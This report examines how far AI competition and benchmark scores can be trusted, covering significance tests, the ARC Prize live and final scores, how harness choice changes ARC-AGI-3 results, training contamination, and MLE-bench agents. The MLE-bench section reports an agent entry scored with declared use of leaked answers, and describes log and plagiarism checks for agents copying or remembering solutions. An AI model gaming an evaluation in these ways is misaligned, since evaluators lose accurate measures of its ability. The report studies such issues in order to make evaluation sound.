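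*McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which two entries differ. If A and B were equally good, each such task would be like a coin toss. A won all six of the tasks on which it differed from B, and six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only 3 percent of the time (2 × (½)⁶). Against C, A won ten and lost four, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. A is therefore fairly clearly better than B, but its lead over C could well be luck.

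The same counts give a standard error for the difference. If one entry alone solves b tasks and the other alone solves c, out of n tasks in total, it is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This comes to 10 points for A and B, and 17 for A and C.

The *bootstrap* can be applied to a whole ranking at once. The organisers draw 20 tasks at random from the 20 in the table, replacing each one before the next draw, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. They rank the entries on this new set and repeat this thousands of times. With the results in the table, A would finish ahead of B in more than 99.9 percent of the sets. It would finish ahead of C in 94 percent, level in 3 percent and behind in 3 percent.

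The bootstrap makes A's lead over B look safer than McNemar's test does. The 20 tasks include none that B solves and A fails, so no resample can include one either, though such tasks may well exist outside the test. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) describes both approaches and stresses that such checks matter most when there are few test cases. The two are also most likely to disagree then, so organisers of small tests should report both.

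### Live and final scores in the 2025 ARC Prize

In each ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In the 2025 contest, teams saw live scores on one hidden set of 120 tasks, and ARC Prize computed the final scores on another set of 120. The live scores of four of the five prizewinners are known.

| Team | Live score | Final score | Drop in points | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors |
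|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| The ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The two scores come from different tasks, so they cannot be paired, and the standard error of the drop is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/120 + p₂(1 − p₂)/120).

Comparing a live score with a final score only makes sense if both belong to the same entry. The ARChitects scored 21.67 percent live and 16.53 percent in the final test, a drop of about five points. An undated list of live scores from ARC Prize has them at 16.94 percent, which would suggest almost no drop, but they report that they got that score on 11 August with an older kind of model, before switching to the one that scored 21.67 percent.

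The other rows are less certain. Barbadillo (2025) writes in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* that he reached 11.94 percent in April and never improved on it, so the final score probably belongs to the same program. ARC Prize (2025) describes MindsAI's prizewinning system as one that scored 15.42 percent, which again suggests a single entry. NVIDIA announced the live score of its team, NVARC, without specifying which submission earned it.

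Barbadillo lost almost half his score, and his method invites the most suspicion. He started from the ARChitects' 2024 program, which scored 7 percent live, and raised the score partly by trying different settings. In his working notes, *Iteration 01 architects baseline*, he wondered whether to use the hidden test as his development set. His final score was close to that of the unmodified program. But chance alone would produce a gap of 1.5 standard errors or more, up or down, about 15 percent of the time, so one such gap among four teams is unremarkable.

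All four scores fell, by an average of 4.2 points, which seems like stronger evidence. If the four results were independent, the average drop would have a standard error of 2.4 points, making it 1.8 standard errors. But NVARC also built on the ARChitects' 2024 program, so the same tasks were probably hard for at least some of the entries. If chance affected all four scores equally, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the drop only 0.9 standard errors. The final tasks may also have been slightly harder for programs, even though at least two people had solved every task in both sets.

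Some overfitting is still likely. The ARChitects used 17 submissions for their new model. If these had been equally good variants whose results had a correlation of 0.75, picking the best would have raised the live score by about three points. The team suspects that it had already overfitted to ARC's public evaluation tasks. Its results on those tasks led it to expect about 26 percent, and it attributes the lower live score of 21.67 percent partly to this overfitting. But the fall is also within the range of chance. With a score of 30 percent on 120 tasks, the choice of tasks alone creates an uncertainty of about four points. The margins the team gives for its own tests are only one or two points, too small to include this.

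Organisers would need about 1,400 tasks in each set to detect three points of overfitting at this level of difficulty, because with fewer tasks the drop would be less than twice its standard error. It would be easier to take a few programs written before either set existed and run them on both. If those programs also lost four points, the final tasks were harder. If they didn't, overfitting would become the more likely explanation.

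### Why the live leader is missing

Giotto.ai, a Swiss company, is first on the undated list of live scores with 27.08 percent but is not among the final prizewinners. Chance is unlikely to be the reason, because a final score above 6.53 percent would have been enough for fifth place, and a fall from 27.08 percent to that level would be more than four standard errors.

A better explanation is that Giotto.ai probably declined to publish its solution in time, though neither side seems to have confirmed this. ARC Prize required teams to publish their solutions before they could receive an official final score. AI CERTS's *Giotto.ai Bets on Reasoning-Based Models to Lead Swiss AGI Charge* reports that the company was keeping its model's parameters private until it had settled its intellectual-property strategy, and was seeking more than $200 million from investors. It had also promised to release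 code after the contest. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that may be Giotto.ai's, with the same number of parameters, 200 million, and a live score of 27 percent.

ARC Prize (2024) gives 55.5 percent as the best score in the 2024 contest, but the first prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5 percent, because the top scorer, MindsAI, had not published its solution. A list of prizewinners can therefore leave out the top-scoring entry for reasons unrelated to its performance.

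Giotto.ai had also lost the lead on the public leaderboard by the end, if NVIDIA's account is right that NVARC finished first there. The gap between 27.64 and 27.08 percent is two thirds of one task. Teams can apparently earn partial credit for a task, presumably because some tasks have more than one test grid. Fourth and fifth place in the final ranking, at 6.67 and 6.53 percent, were a sixth of a task apart. Both places paid $5,000, so their order did not affect the prize money.

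First place is harder to judge because the published totals don't show how many tasks both programs solved. NVARC solved the equivalent of about 29 tasks and the ARChitects about 20. If the ARChitects solved no more than four tasks that NVARC missed, McNemar's test gives a probability of under 5 percent that a lead this large would arise by chance. But if the two programs' successes were unrelated, they would have solved only about five of the same tasks, and NVARC would have led 24 to 15 on the rest. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in five.

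### Rankings that depend on the scoring rule

Organisers can get different winners from the same entries and the same test by adding up the results differently. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) covers 150 contests in which programs analyse medical images, for example by outlining a tumour on a scan. The researchers found that the outcome varied with the metric, and concluded that an entry's rank is generally not robust to the choice of test data, the ranking scheme, or the experts who drew the reference outlines.

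The ranking scheme can decide the winner. In an invented example, two programs outline a tumour on three scans, and the organisers measure how far each outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 1. The first program scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, and the second scores 0.90 every time. The second wins on the average, by 0.90 to 0.70. The first wins on the median, by 0.95 to 0.90, and also wins if the organisers rank the programs on each scan and then average the ranks. Many scoring rules would rank the first program higher, although a hospital would probably prefer the second, because a badly missed tumour matters more than a slightly neater outline.

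More test cases don't solve this problem. With a million scans in the same proportions, ranking by the average and ranking by the median would still give different results, though each result would be very precise. Organisers have to decide which errors matter before they see the results. They can then check whether other reasonable rules would have produced the same winner.

The top of a ranking sometimes holds up when the test cases are resampled. *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024) reports that the winner of a 2023 contest in outlining lymph nodes in the chest came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, and also under the other common ways of combining the scores. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports a similar check on two leaderboards for web-search programs. The top program on each never fell below third in 1,000 samples, but the fifth-placed one had less than a 50 percent chance of staying fifth.

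A more recent medical contest, on eye scans of patients with macular degeneration, produced a fairly secure ranking for one task and a ranking that meant very little for the other. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) found that the winner of the first task differed significantly from every other team, while the margins of error for third to ninth place overlapped heavily. In the second task, predicting how the disease would progress, no two teams differed significantly. The best program's score came almost entirely from patients whose condition stayed stable, the largest group, and the programs had not learned to tell improvement from decline.

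Top places tend to be more stable than middle ones because the teams there are further apart in ability. If the true abilities of 1,000 teams follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six points, neighbouring teams near the middle are about 0.015 points apart, while the best two are typically about 1.7 points apart. A test of ordinary size cannot order the middle of such a field, though it may be able to identify a small group at the top.

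### The luck of the winner

When many teams compete, the highest score usually belongs to a team that was both good and lucky, so the winning score tends to overstate how good that team's system is, even if no team saw any feedback.

In a hypothetical competition, ten teams take a test of 50 problems. Nine would solve 66 percent of all possible problems, and the tenth would solve 70 percent. If their results were independent, the best team would win only about 22 percent of the time. The winning score would average about 77 percent, well above what any team could sustain. If the entries were similar enough for their results to have a correlation of 0.75, the best team would win about 41 percent of the time. With 5,000 problems, it would win almost every time.

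A rough correction is to pull each score towards the average of the field. If s is the standard deviation of the teams' true abilities and e is the standard error of a score, the share of a team's lead that should carry over to a new test is

s²/(s² + e²)

If s is six points and e is 6.6, the share is 0.45, so a winner who scored 20 points above the average should expect to score about nine points above it next time. With 5,000 problems, the share would be 0.99. The correction assumes bell-shaped distributions, and organisers have to estimate s from the scores themselves. It is therefore least reliable for an outstanding entry that doesn't resemble the rest.

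When a prize has a fixed score threshold, chance can also affect who wins money. APA-OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-2 category of the 2026 ARC Prize had 3,543 teams. Four teams passed the 85 percent threshold and shared a $150,000 bonus. On 120 tasks, a program with a true success rate of 83 percent would reach that threshold about a third of the time. The winner's score of 91.25 percent, reported by Faisal in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), is well above the threshold and too far above the 2025 scores for sampling error to explain the improvement.

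### What organisers can publish besides ranks

The simplest addition is a margin of error for each score. *Competitions in AI* (2023) describes how to calculate one without rerunning the programs, by taking 10,000 bootstrap samples of a contest's existing results and leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of each entry's resulting scores.

Two entries can be distinguishable even when their margins overlap. In the invented table above, A's range is about 50 to 90 percent and B's is about 19 to 61, yet the task-by-task comparison favours A fairly clearly. Readers may assume otherwise, so *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme* (2023) recommends also giving an interval for each entry's difference from the best one.

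Organisers can use these differences to declare a tie between the leader and every entry whose interval includes zero. They can then split the prize or test the tied entries on more tasks. If 40 rivals were all as good as the leader, a 5 percent error rate would wrongly exclude about two of them, so a large contest needs a stricter limit for each comparison. A tie doesn't prove that two entries are equally good, since nearly everyone would tie for first on a very small test.

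Organisers would help outsiders most by publishing each entry's result on every task, because outsiders could then run any of these checks themselves, try another scoring rule, or see whether two entries fail on the same tasks. In a code competition, the organisers can number the tasks arbitrarily and list which entries solved which, without revealing the questions. In a prediction contest, this would reveal the answers, since a team that knows which of its yes-or-no predictions were wrong can reverse them. The organisers would therefore have to retire the test set before publishing these results.

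## What a competition score says about AI capability

A winning score shows what the best of many teams achieved with the models available on the contest's hardware. It measures a whole system: the model, the extra training a team gave it, the software around it and the computing time it used. Most large contests run entries offline, which excludes the strongest models because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them only over a network. A winning score can therefore be impressive for a small machine but far below what AI can do elsewhere.

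### The best of thousands of attempts

If one team out of thousands solves 90 percent of a hidden test, a program of that size can evidently do the task. But someone who downloads the same base model may score far lower. In the 2025 ARC Prize, first place scored 24.03 percent and fifth place 6.53 percent, although all teams had the same hardware limits and could download the same public models. Most of that gap came from how the teams used the models.

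Low winning scores are harder to interpret. If thousands of teams compete for a large prize and all fail, that is better evidence that the task is difficult than one laboratory's poor result, since a single tester may have used the model badly. But this evidence applies only to the hardware, public models and ideas available that year. In 2025, ARC Prize received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and none came close to the 85 percent needed for the main prize. A year later, four teams passed 85 percent on the same kind of puzzle.

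### The puzzles and the three sets of tasks

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a program can learn something new. Each puzzle usually gives the solver about three example pairs of grids. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several empty outlines, each with one coloured dot inside, and the second grid shows each outline filled with its dot's colour. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the whole second grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allows two attempts per grid and gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong cell.

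Each ARC-AGI task has its own rule, but working it out takes only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and counting. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version introduced in 2025, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every task, but not that a single person could solve them all.

The ARC Prize contest has public practice tasks and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The *semi-private* set determines the live scores. ARC Prize also uses it to test company models, so a few of its tasks may leak over time. The *private* set determines the final ranking and never goes to a company's servers.

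A winner's final score and a company model's score always come from different tasks. The winner's live score is more comparable to the company model's score because both come from the semi-private set, but a team can tune its program to live scores.

### Contest winners and company models

The table compares the contest winners on ARC-AGI-2 with leading systems that run over a network. The figures come from ARC Prize, except the 2026 winner's, which Faisal reported.

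| Year | System | Where it ran | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | offline | private | 24.03% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | over a network | semi-private | 37.6% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | over a network | semi-private | 54% |
| 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | offline | private | 91.25% |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 | over a network | semi-private | 95.8% |

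The winner of the 2025 contest was far from the best AI system. NVIDIA said that NVARC's winning model, with 4 billion parameters, had outperformed "far larger, more expensive models". It had beaten some, but even its live score of 27.64 percent was ten points below Opus 4.5's and about half that of Poetiq's system.

Cost explains part of the difference. According to ARC Prize (2025), NVARC's program cost $0.20 per task, Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 and Poetiq's system cost about $30. At those rates, running 120 tasks would cost $24 with NVARC's program and about $3,600 with Poetiq's system. NVARC's result was strong for its budget, and the contest was designed to find such results.

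The gap between contest entries and company models changes from year to year. In 2024, ARC Prize was surprised that scores on its open leaderboard, where entrants could use large company models and about 1,000 times as much computing, rose roughly in step with contest scores. By the end of 2025, the company models were well ahead. In 2026 the gap nearly closed again, with 4.6 points between Fields Model and GPT-6.2. With 120 tasks in each set, that difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it could be due to chance. Both scores are also so close to 100 percent that the test can barely distinguish the two systems.

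GPT-6.2 and a contest entry can score similarly on these puzzles without being equally capable, because GPT-6.2 is a general-purpose model and teams build contest entries for one kind of task. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the 2026 live leaderboard. That is well above the live score NVARC achieved a year earlier with a model about fifty times larger. A 76-million-parameter model probably couldn't write a legal brief or find a bug in a large program. A high score on these puzzles is therefore poor evidence of general ability unless the same system also does well on very different tasks.

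### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

The score, called *relative human action efficiency*, compares the number of actions a program needs on each level with the number needed by people playing the game for the first time. A program scores 100 percent if it completes every level in no more actions than this human baseline. A program that finishes every game can still lose points for extra actions, so a score of 70 percent does not mean it solved 70 percent of the games. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

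The research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing alone with the entry Fields Model, came second. A $700,000 prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. On ARC-AGI-2, Chen came first and Tufa Labs second. It is very unlikely that the same two led both contests because they were lucky with the tasks, so they probably had methods or skills that worked on both ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and ARC-AGI-3's games.

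Tufa Labs' score is slightly higher than the 70.3 percent that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in ARC Prize's standard test. However, the same OpenAI model scored 100 percent when ARC Prize ran it with different software, so Tufa Labs' higher score does not show that an offline program has overtaken one of the strongest company models.

### How the harness changes the score

When a language model plays one of these games, the software around it, called the harness, determines what information from earlier turns is still available to it. ARC Prize uses two harnesses for company models. In the *standard harness*, the model can write notes and keep them from turn to turn. The *provider adapter* uses the memory features offered by the model's developer. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long, which is called *compaction*.

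ARC Prize tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in both harnesses and with different amounts of reasoning per turn. These are the scores and total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
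| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The choice of harness affected the model's score more than the amount of reasoning did. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model scored 96.7 percent with the adapter on and reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

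The adapter's runs were cheaper at every level in the table, so it did not win by spending more on computing. Constantin adds that, where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on each turn. More reasoning also lowered the total cost, because the model then needed fewer actions to finish a game. All of these runs cost more than the $10,000 limit for one run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

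Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Constantin points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize's *Results* could mislead readers in the same way, because it lists 7.78 and 99.95 percent in one column without naming the harness.

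### OpenAI's objection to the standard harness

The provider adapter followed a public disagreement in the summer of 2026. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from learning. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only past moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its own products.

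When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about one sixth as much output. Both settings are available to all developers who use OpenAI's interface. OpenAI concluded that model comparisons should use such settings because they match how people use the models.

ARC Prize chose a plain harness so that all models would face the same conditions. If each company supplies its own software, a higher score may come from better software instead of a better model. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that a company makes available to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He rejected software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that letting companies use different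 settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

OpenAI is right that identical conditions can be less fair to some models than to others. A harness that discards earlier reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than one trained to write itself good notes. But OpenAI's figures don't show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent. Sol's 38.3 percent came from the public games, while ARC Prize tests models on semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, so its improved score might also have been lower on the semi-private games.

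ARC Prize now reports both harnesses separately, and the order of the leading models depends on which one a reader picks:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2 percent in the standard harness, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79 percent in November. The difference may come from different reasoning levels or a retest, but Fable 5.2 leads there on either figure. Its 97.7 percent score comes from ARC Prize's list, which doesn't specify the harness. This is probably the adapter score, because the list also shows the adapter scores of the other two models.

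With the adapter, all three models score close to the maximum, so the test barely separates them. The standard harness separates them clearly, but it partly measures how well a model performs without memory features that its users would normally have. The adapter scores are more relevant to a company choosing a model for long tasks, if it will use the same features.

### Software built for the test

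Some developers go further and write a harness specifically for these games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema. It has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.3 percent in the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's settings.

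That figure is somewhat too high for a single attempt. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80, this time with more reasoning, and kept the better result. They also worked with published games, so they could have adapted Schema to those games, perhaps without noticing. Even so, their result makes it hard to argue that Sol's 13.3 percent reflected a fixed limit of the model.

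Chollet's rule would exclude Schema from the comparison of company models, but contest teams may write such software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built systems that run under strict computing limits. Tufa Labs' 72.56 percent is therefore the score of a specialised system, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent is the score of a general model with minimal help. A fair contest between the two models would give both specialised software and the same budget.

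Unlike Schema's result, a score in the contest comes from games that the developers had never seen. A team whose rules only work in the public games will score low on the private ones. A useful next step would be to run Schema on the semi-private games with its settings frozen and a single attempt per game.

### Data retention and Claude Fable 5

To limit leaks from the semi-private set, ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree to *zero data retention*, meaning the company does not store the tasks after the model answers them.

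This requirement can delay the testing of a model that is already on sale. In June 2026, data-retention terms delayed ARC Prize's testing of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. ARC Prize now lists the model at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for the model, but several other models also lack one, so data retention may not be the reason.

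During such a delay, a leaderboard can leave out one of the best models available, and readers may mistake the highest listed score for the highest possible score. Outsiders can still test the model on public tasks, as Zeng and colleagues did with Fable 5, because those tasks don't have to be kept secret. The results are weaker evidence, since the model may have been trained on them.

An offline contest avoids this problem but leaves out models like Fable 5. ARC Prize's two leaderboards cover more than either would alone, but the company leaderboard depends on an agreement that outsiders can't check. ARC Prize acknowledges the risk of leaks and tries to limit it by releasing a new version of its benchmark about once a year.

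### Overfitting to a test nobody has seen

Keeping tasks secret may not prevent overfitting. ARC Prize claims that models can now overfit to hidden tasks if these are too similar to public ones.

Suppose that the hidden and public puzzles combine the same few hundred basic ideas, such as mirroring a shape, filling an outline or letting objects fall until they hit something. A developer can train a model on the public puzzles and on many thousands of computer-generated variations. Each hidden puzzle will still be new to the model, but it will often combine ideas that the model has practised. A person seeing the puzzle for the first time has not had this practice, so equal scores would not mean equal ability to learn.

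This differs from adaptive overfitting because the developer needs no feedback from the hidden test. The score may even be an accurate estimate of how the model will do on more puzzles of this kind. But ARC's designers wanted to measure something broader, how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and the similarity makes the test less suited to measuring that.

ARC Prize's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software gave the model grids of whole numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's own displays use those colours for those numbers. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers correctly one time in 90.

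The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material. But the model could have learned the colour code from papers, websites or program code about ARC without being trained on many puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. ARC Prize believes familiarity with its data helps models, but says it can't tell how much, or whether companies train on such data deliberately.

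Testers could check whether a model depends on ARC's familiar format by replacing the ten numbers with arbitrary symbols, using a different code for every puzzle. A lower score would show that it does. If the score didn't fall, the model might still have been trained on the underlying ideas. To test for that, somebody who doesn't know ARC would have to write puzzles based on other ideas, and people would have to try them so that testers could match their difficulty to ARC's.

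ARC Prize also tracks the gap between models' scores on public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a sign that the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check is poorly suited to detecting the problem described here, because practice on similar puzzles should raise both scores. The gap must also shrink as both scores approach 100 percent, even if nothing has leaked.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to other puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 had roughly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but its Witness score was within the margin of error of the scores of Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It gave the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored lower than its predecessor,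 Opus 4.8, on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data for that kind of game, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Two games are too few to settle the question. Still, a private test run by someone else is a good way to check such claims, and a gain that appears on only one of two similar tests is reason for suspicion.

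Contest entries also benefit from training on material that resembles the test. NVARC made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles and trained its model further on the examples of each new task while solving it. Contest winners have to publish their methods, so outsiders can see how they prepared, which nobody outside Google can do for Gemini 3. ARC Prize's response is to keep changing the test. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

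### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes

The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes allow a closer comparison between contest entries and a company model, with newly written problems. The answer to each problem is a whole number, so a computer can grade it without checking a proof. The second round gave the offline entries five hours for 50 problems, an average of six minutes each.

The team Numina won the first round in 2024 by solving 29 of the 50 final problems, and NVIDIA's team won the second in 2025 with 34. This gain of ten percentage points is small, since its standard error would be nearly ten even if both sets had been equally hard. But the organisers had made the second set harder, so the true improvement was probably larger than the difference in scores. As with First Proof's batches of research problems, running the 2024 winner on the 2025 problems would have measured progress better.

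The organisers also tested a version of OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest reasoning models, on problems from the second round's public leaderboard. It solved more than 40 of the 50, while the best Kaggle entries solved around 34. Because both faced the same problems, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, as it might in the ARC comparisons. Computing power can explain some of it, since o3 did not have to run within Kaggle's limits. The organisers could have run the top Kaggle entries on much faster machines with more time per problem. Whether those entries then caught up with o3 would have shown if the main obstacle was the contest's hardware or the models themselves.

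Teams had received feedback on these problems during the contest, and any benefit from it should have gone to the Kaggle entries. After the comparison, these problems were no longer secret, but the private set had not been exposed.

These scores are now far out of date as a measure of AI's mathematical ability. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 while working with Claude. Results from a contest limited to downloadable models and six minutes per problem could not have done much to predict that.

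## AI agents as competitors

Language models also compete as *agents*. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it repeatedly run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, so it can train a machine-learning model and prepare an entry largely by itself. Researchers test agents on finished contests, and contestants use them in live ones. Finished contests provide a ranking of people who mostly worked without agents, but the winning solutions have often been public for years. Live contests have new tasks, but an agent's rivals may also be using agents.

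### Medals in 75 finished contests

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle contests into a test for agents. The OpenAI team screened 586 contests by hand and kept those that resembled present-day machine-learning work and whose scoring they could rebuild. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the contests, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten for 15, excluding the time to train models.

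Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues set aside part of the published training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set, and checked that the contest's sample entry scored about the same on the original and new test sets. An agent gets the contest description, the remaining training data and 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It can check that its submission file has the right format, but it never sees a score on the test data.

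The benchmark's software then finds where the agent's score would have placed on the old private leaderboard and awards any medal earned under Kaggle's thresholds. A bronze medal or better requires a place in the top 10 percent in a contest with at least 1,000 teams, but only in the top 40 percent in one with fewer than 250.

In 2024 the best combination of model and harness was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a harness written for Kaggle contests, which won a medal in 16.9 percent of attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4 and 0.8 percent with two general-purpose harnesses. With eight attempts per contest, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1 percent of contests. If every attempt had had the same 16.9 percent chance, it would have done so in 77 percent (1 − 0.831⁸), so the agent must have succeeded repeatedly in some contests and hardly ever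 in others. A team in a live contest couldn't count the best of eight attempts, because it has to choose its final entry before it knows the private scores.

The leaderboard on the benchmark's code page, OpenAI's *mle bench*, has entries up to February 2026. It lists o1-preview's 2024 result as 17.1 percent, slightly above the paper's figure.

| Date | Harness | Model | Attempts with a medal | Declared use of leaked answers |
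|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% | no |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 22.4% | no |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | no |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | no |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | no |
| February 2026 | Disarray | four models together | 77.8% | yes |

Better harnesses account for a good part of the rise. Famou-Agent gained 16 points in under three months with the same model. All of these entries predate the current models, which would probably do better.

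The top score needs a correction because OpenAI lists four contests in which the files given to the agent reveal the answers. In one, on predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, a column names the person who gave the pizza. The four contests are worth at most 5.3 points, so Disarray would still have about 72 percent without them. It may have used other leaks or may be better, but outsiders can't tell because its developers haven't released the code. The "no" in the last column also depends on the developers' own statements.

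MLEvolve's score has a stated margin of 1.3 points, based on repeated runs on the same contests. A different choice of 75 contests would add a standard error of up to 5.6 points.

### Checks for copied and remembered solutions

Chan and colleagues forbade agents to look up solutions online or write predictions from memory. A language model checked the agents' logs for violations, and a plagiarism detector compared each agent's code with the 50 leading public programs from the same contest. More than 60 percent similarity meant disqualification. Neither check found any cheating.

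A plagiarism detector can't catch an agent that writes new code for a winner's strategy it has memorized. To check for this, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest. They averaged the probability that the model gave to each successive token in the contest's main page and its five most popular forum posts, which were usually winners' explanations. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. GPT-4o did no better in the contests where this average was highest.

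Chan and colleagues also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4 percent of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5 percent with the originals. The margins of error are wide enough that the experiment could have missed an effect of about two percentage points, a quarter of the model's score. Both results apply only to GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues do not guarantee that they hold for later models. In early tests, GPT-4's base model could continue the data file of a well-known beginners' contest on the *Titanic* from its first few rows.

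### Why a live medal is stronger evidence

When a live contest opens, nobody has written up the winning solution, so no model can have memorized it. An agent in a live contest also competes against people with the same tools. MLE-bench uses thresholds based on past entrants' scores, some of them more than ten years old, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that newer methods give agents an advantage over those entrants.

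The rebuilt tests can also be easier than the originals. In a contest on recognising spoken words, the new split did not keep speakers in the test and training data separate, according to OpenAI's page, so an agent's model may have been trained on some of the test voices. Because agents and people were scored on different test cases, chance differences in difficulty can also affect the comparison between them, unlike a comparison between two entries in the same contest. This matters most in three of the contests, where the top score is barely above the median and a slightly easier test could earn an average entry a gold medal.

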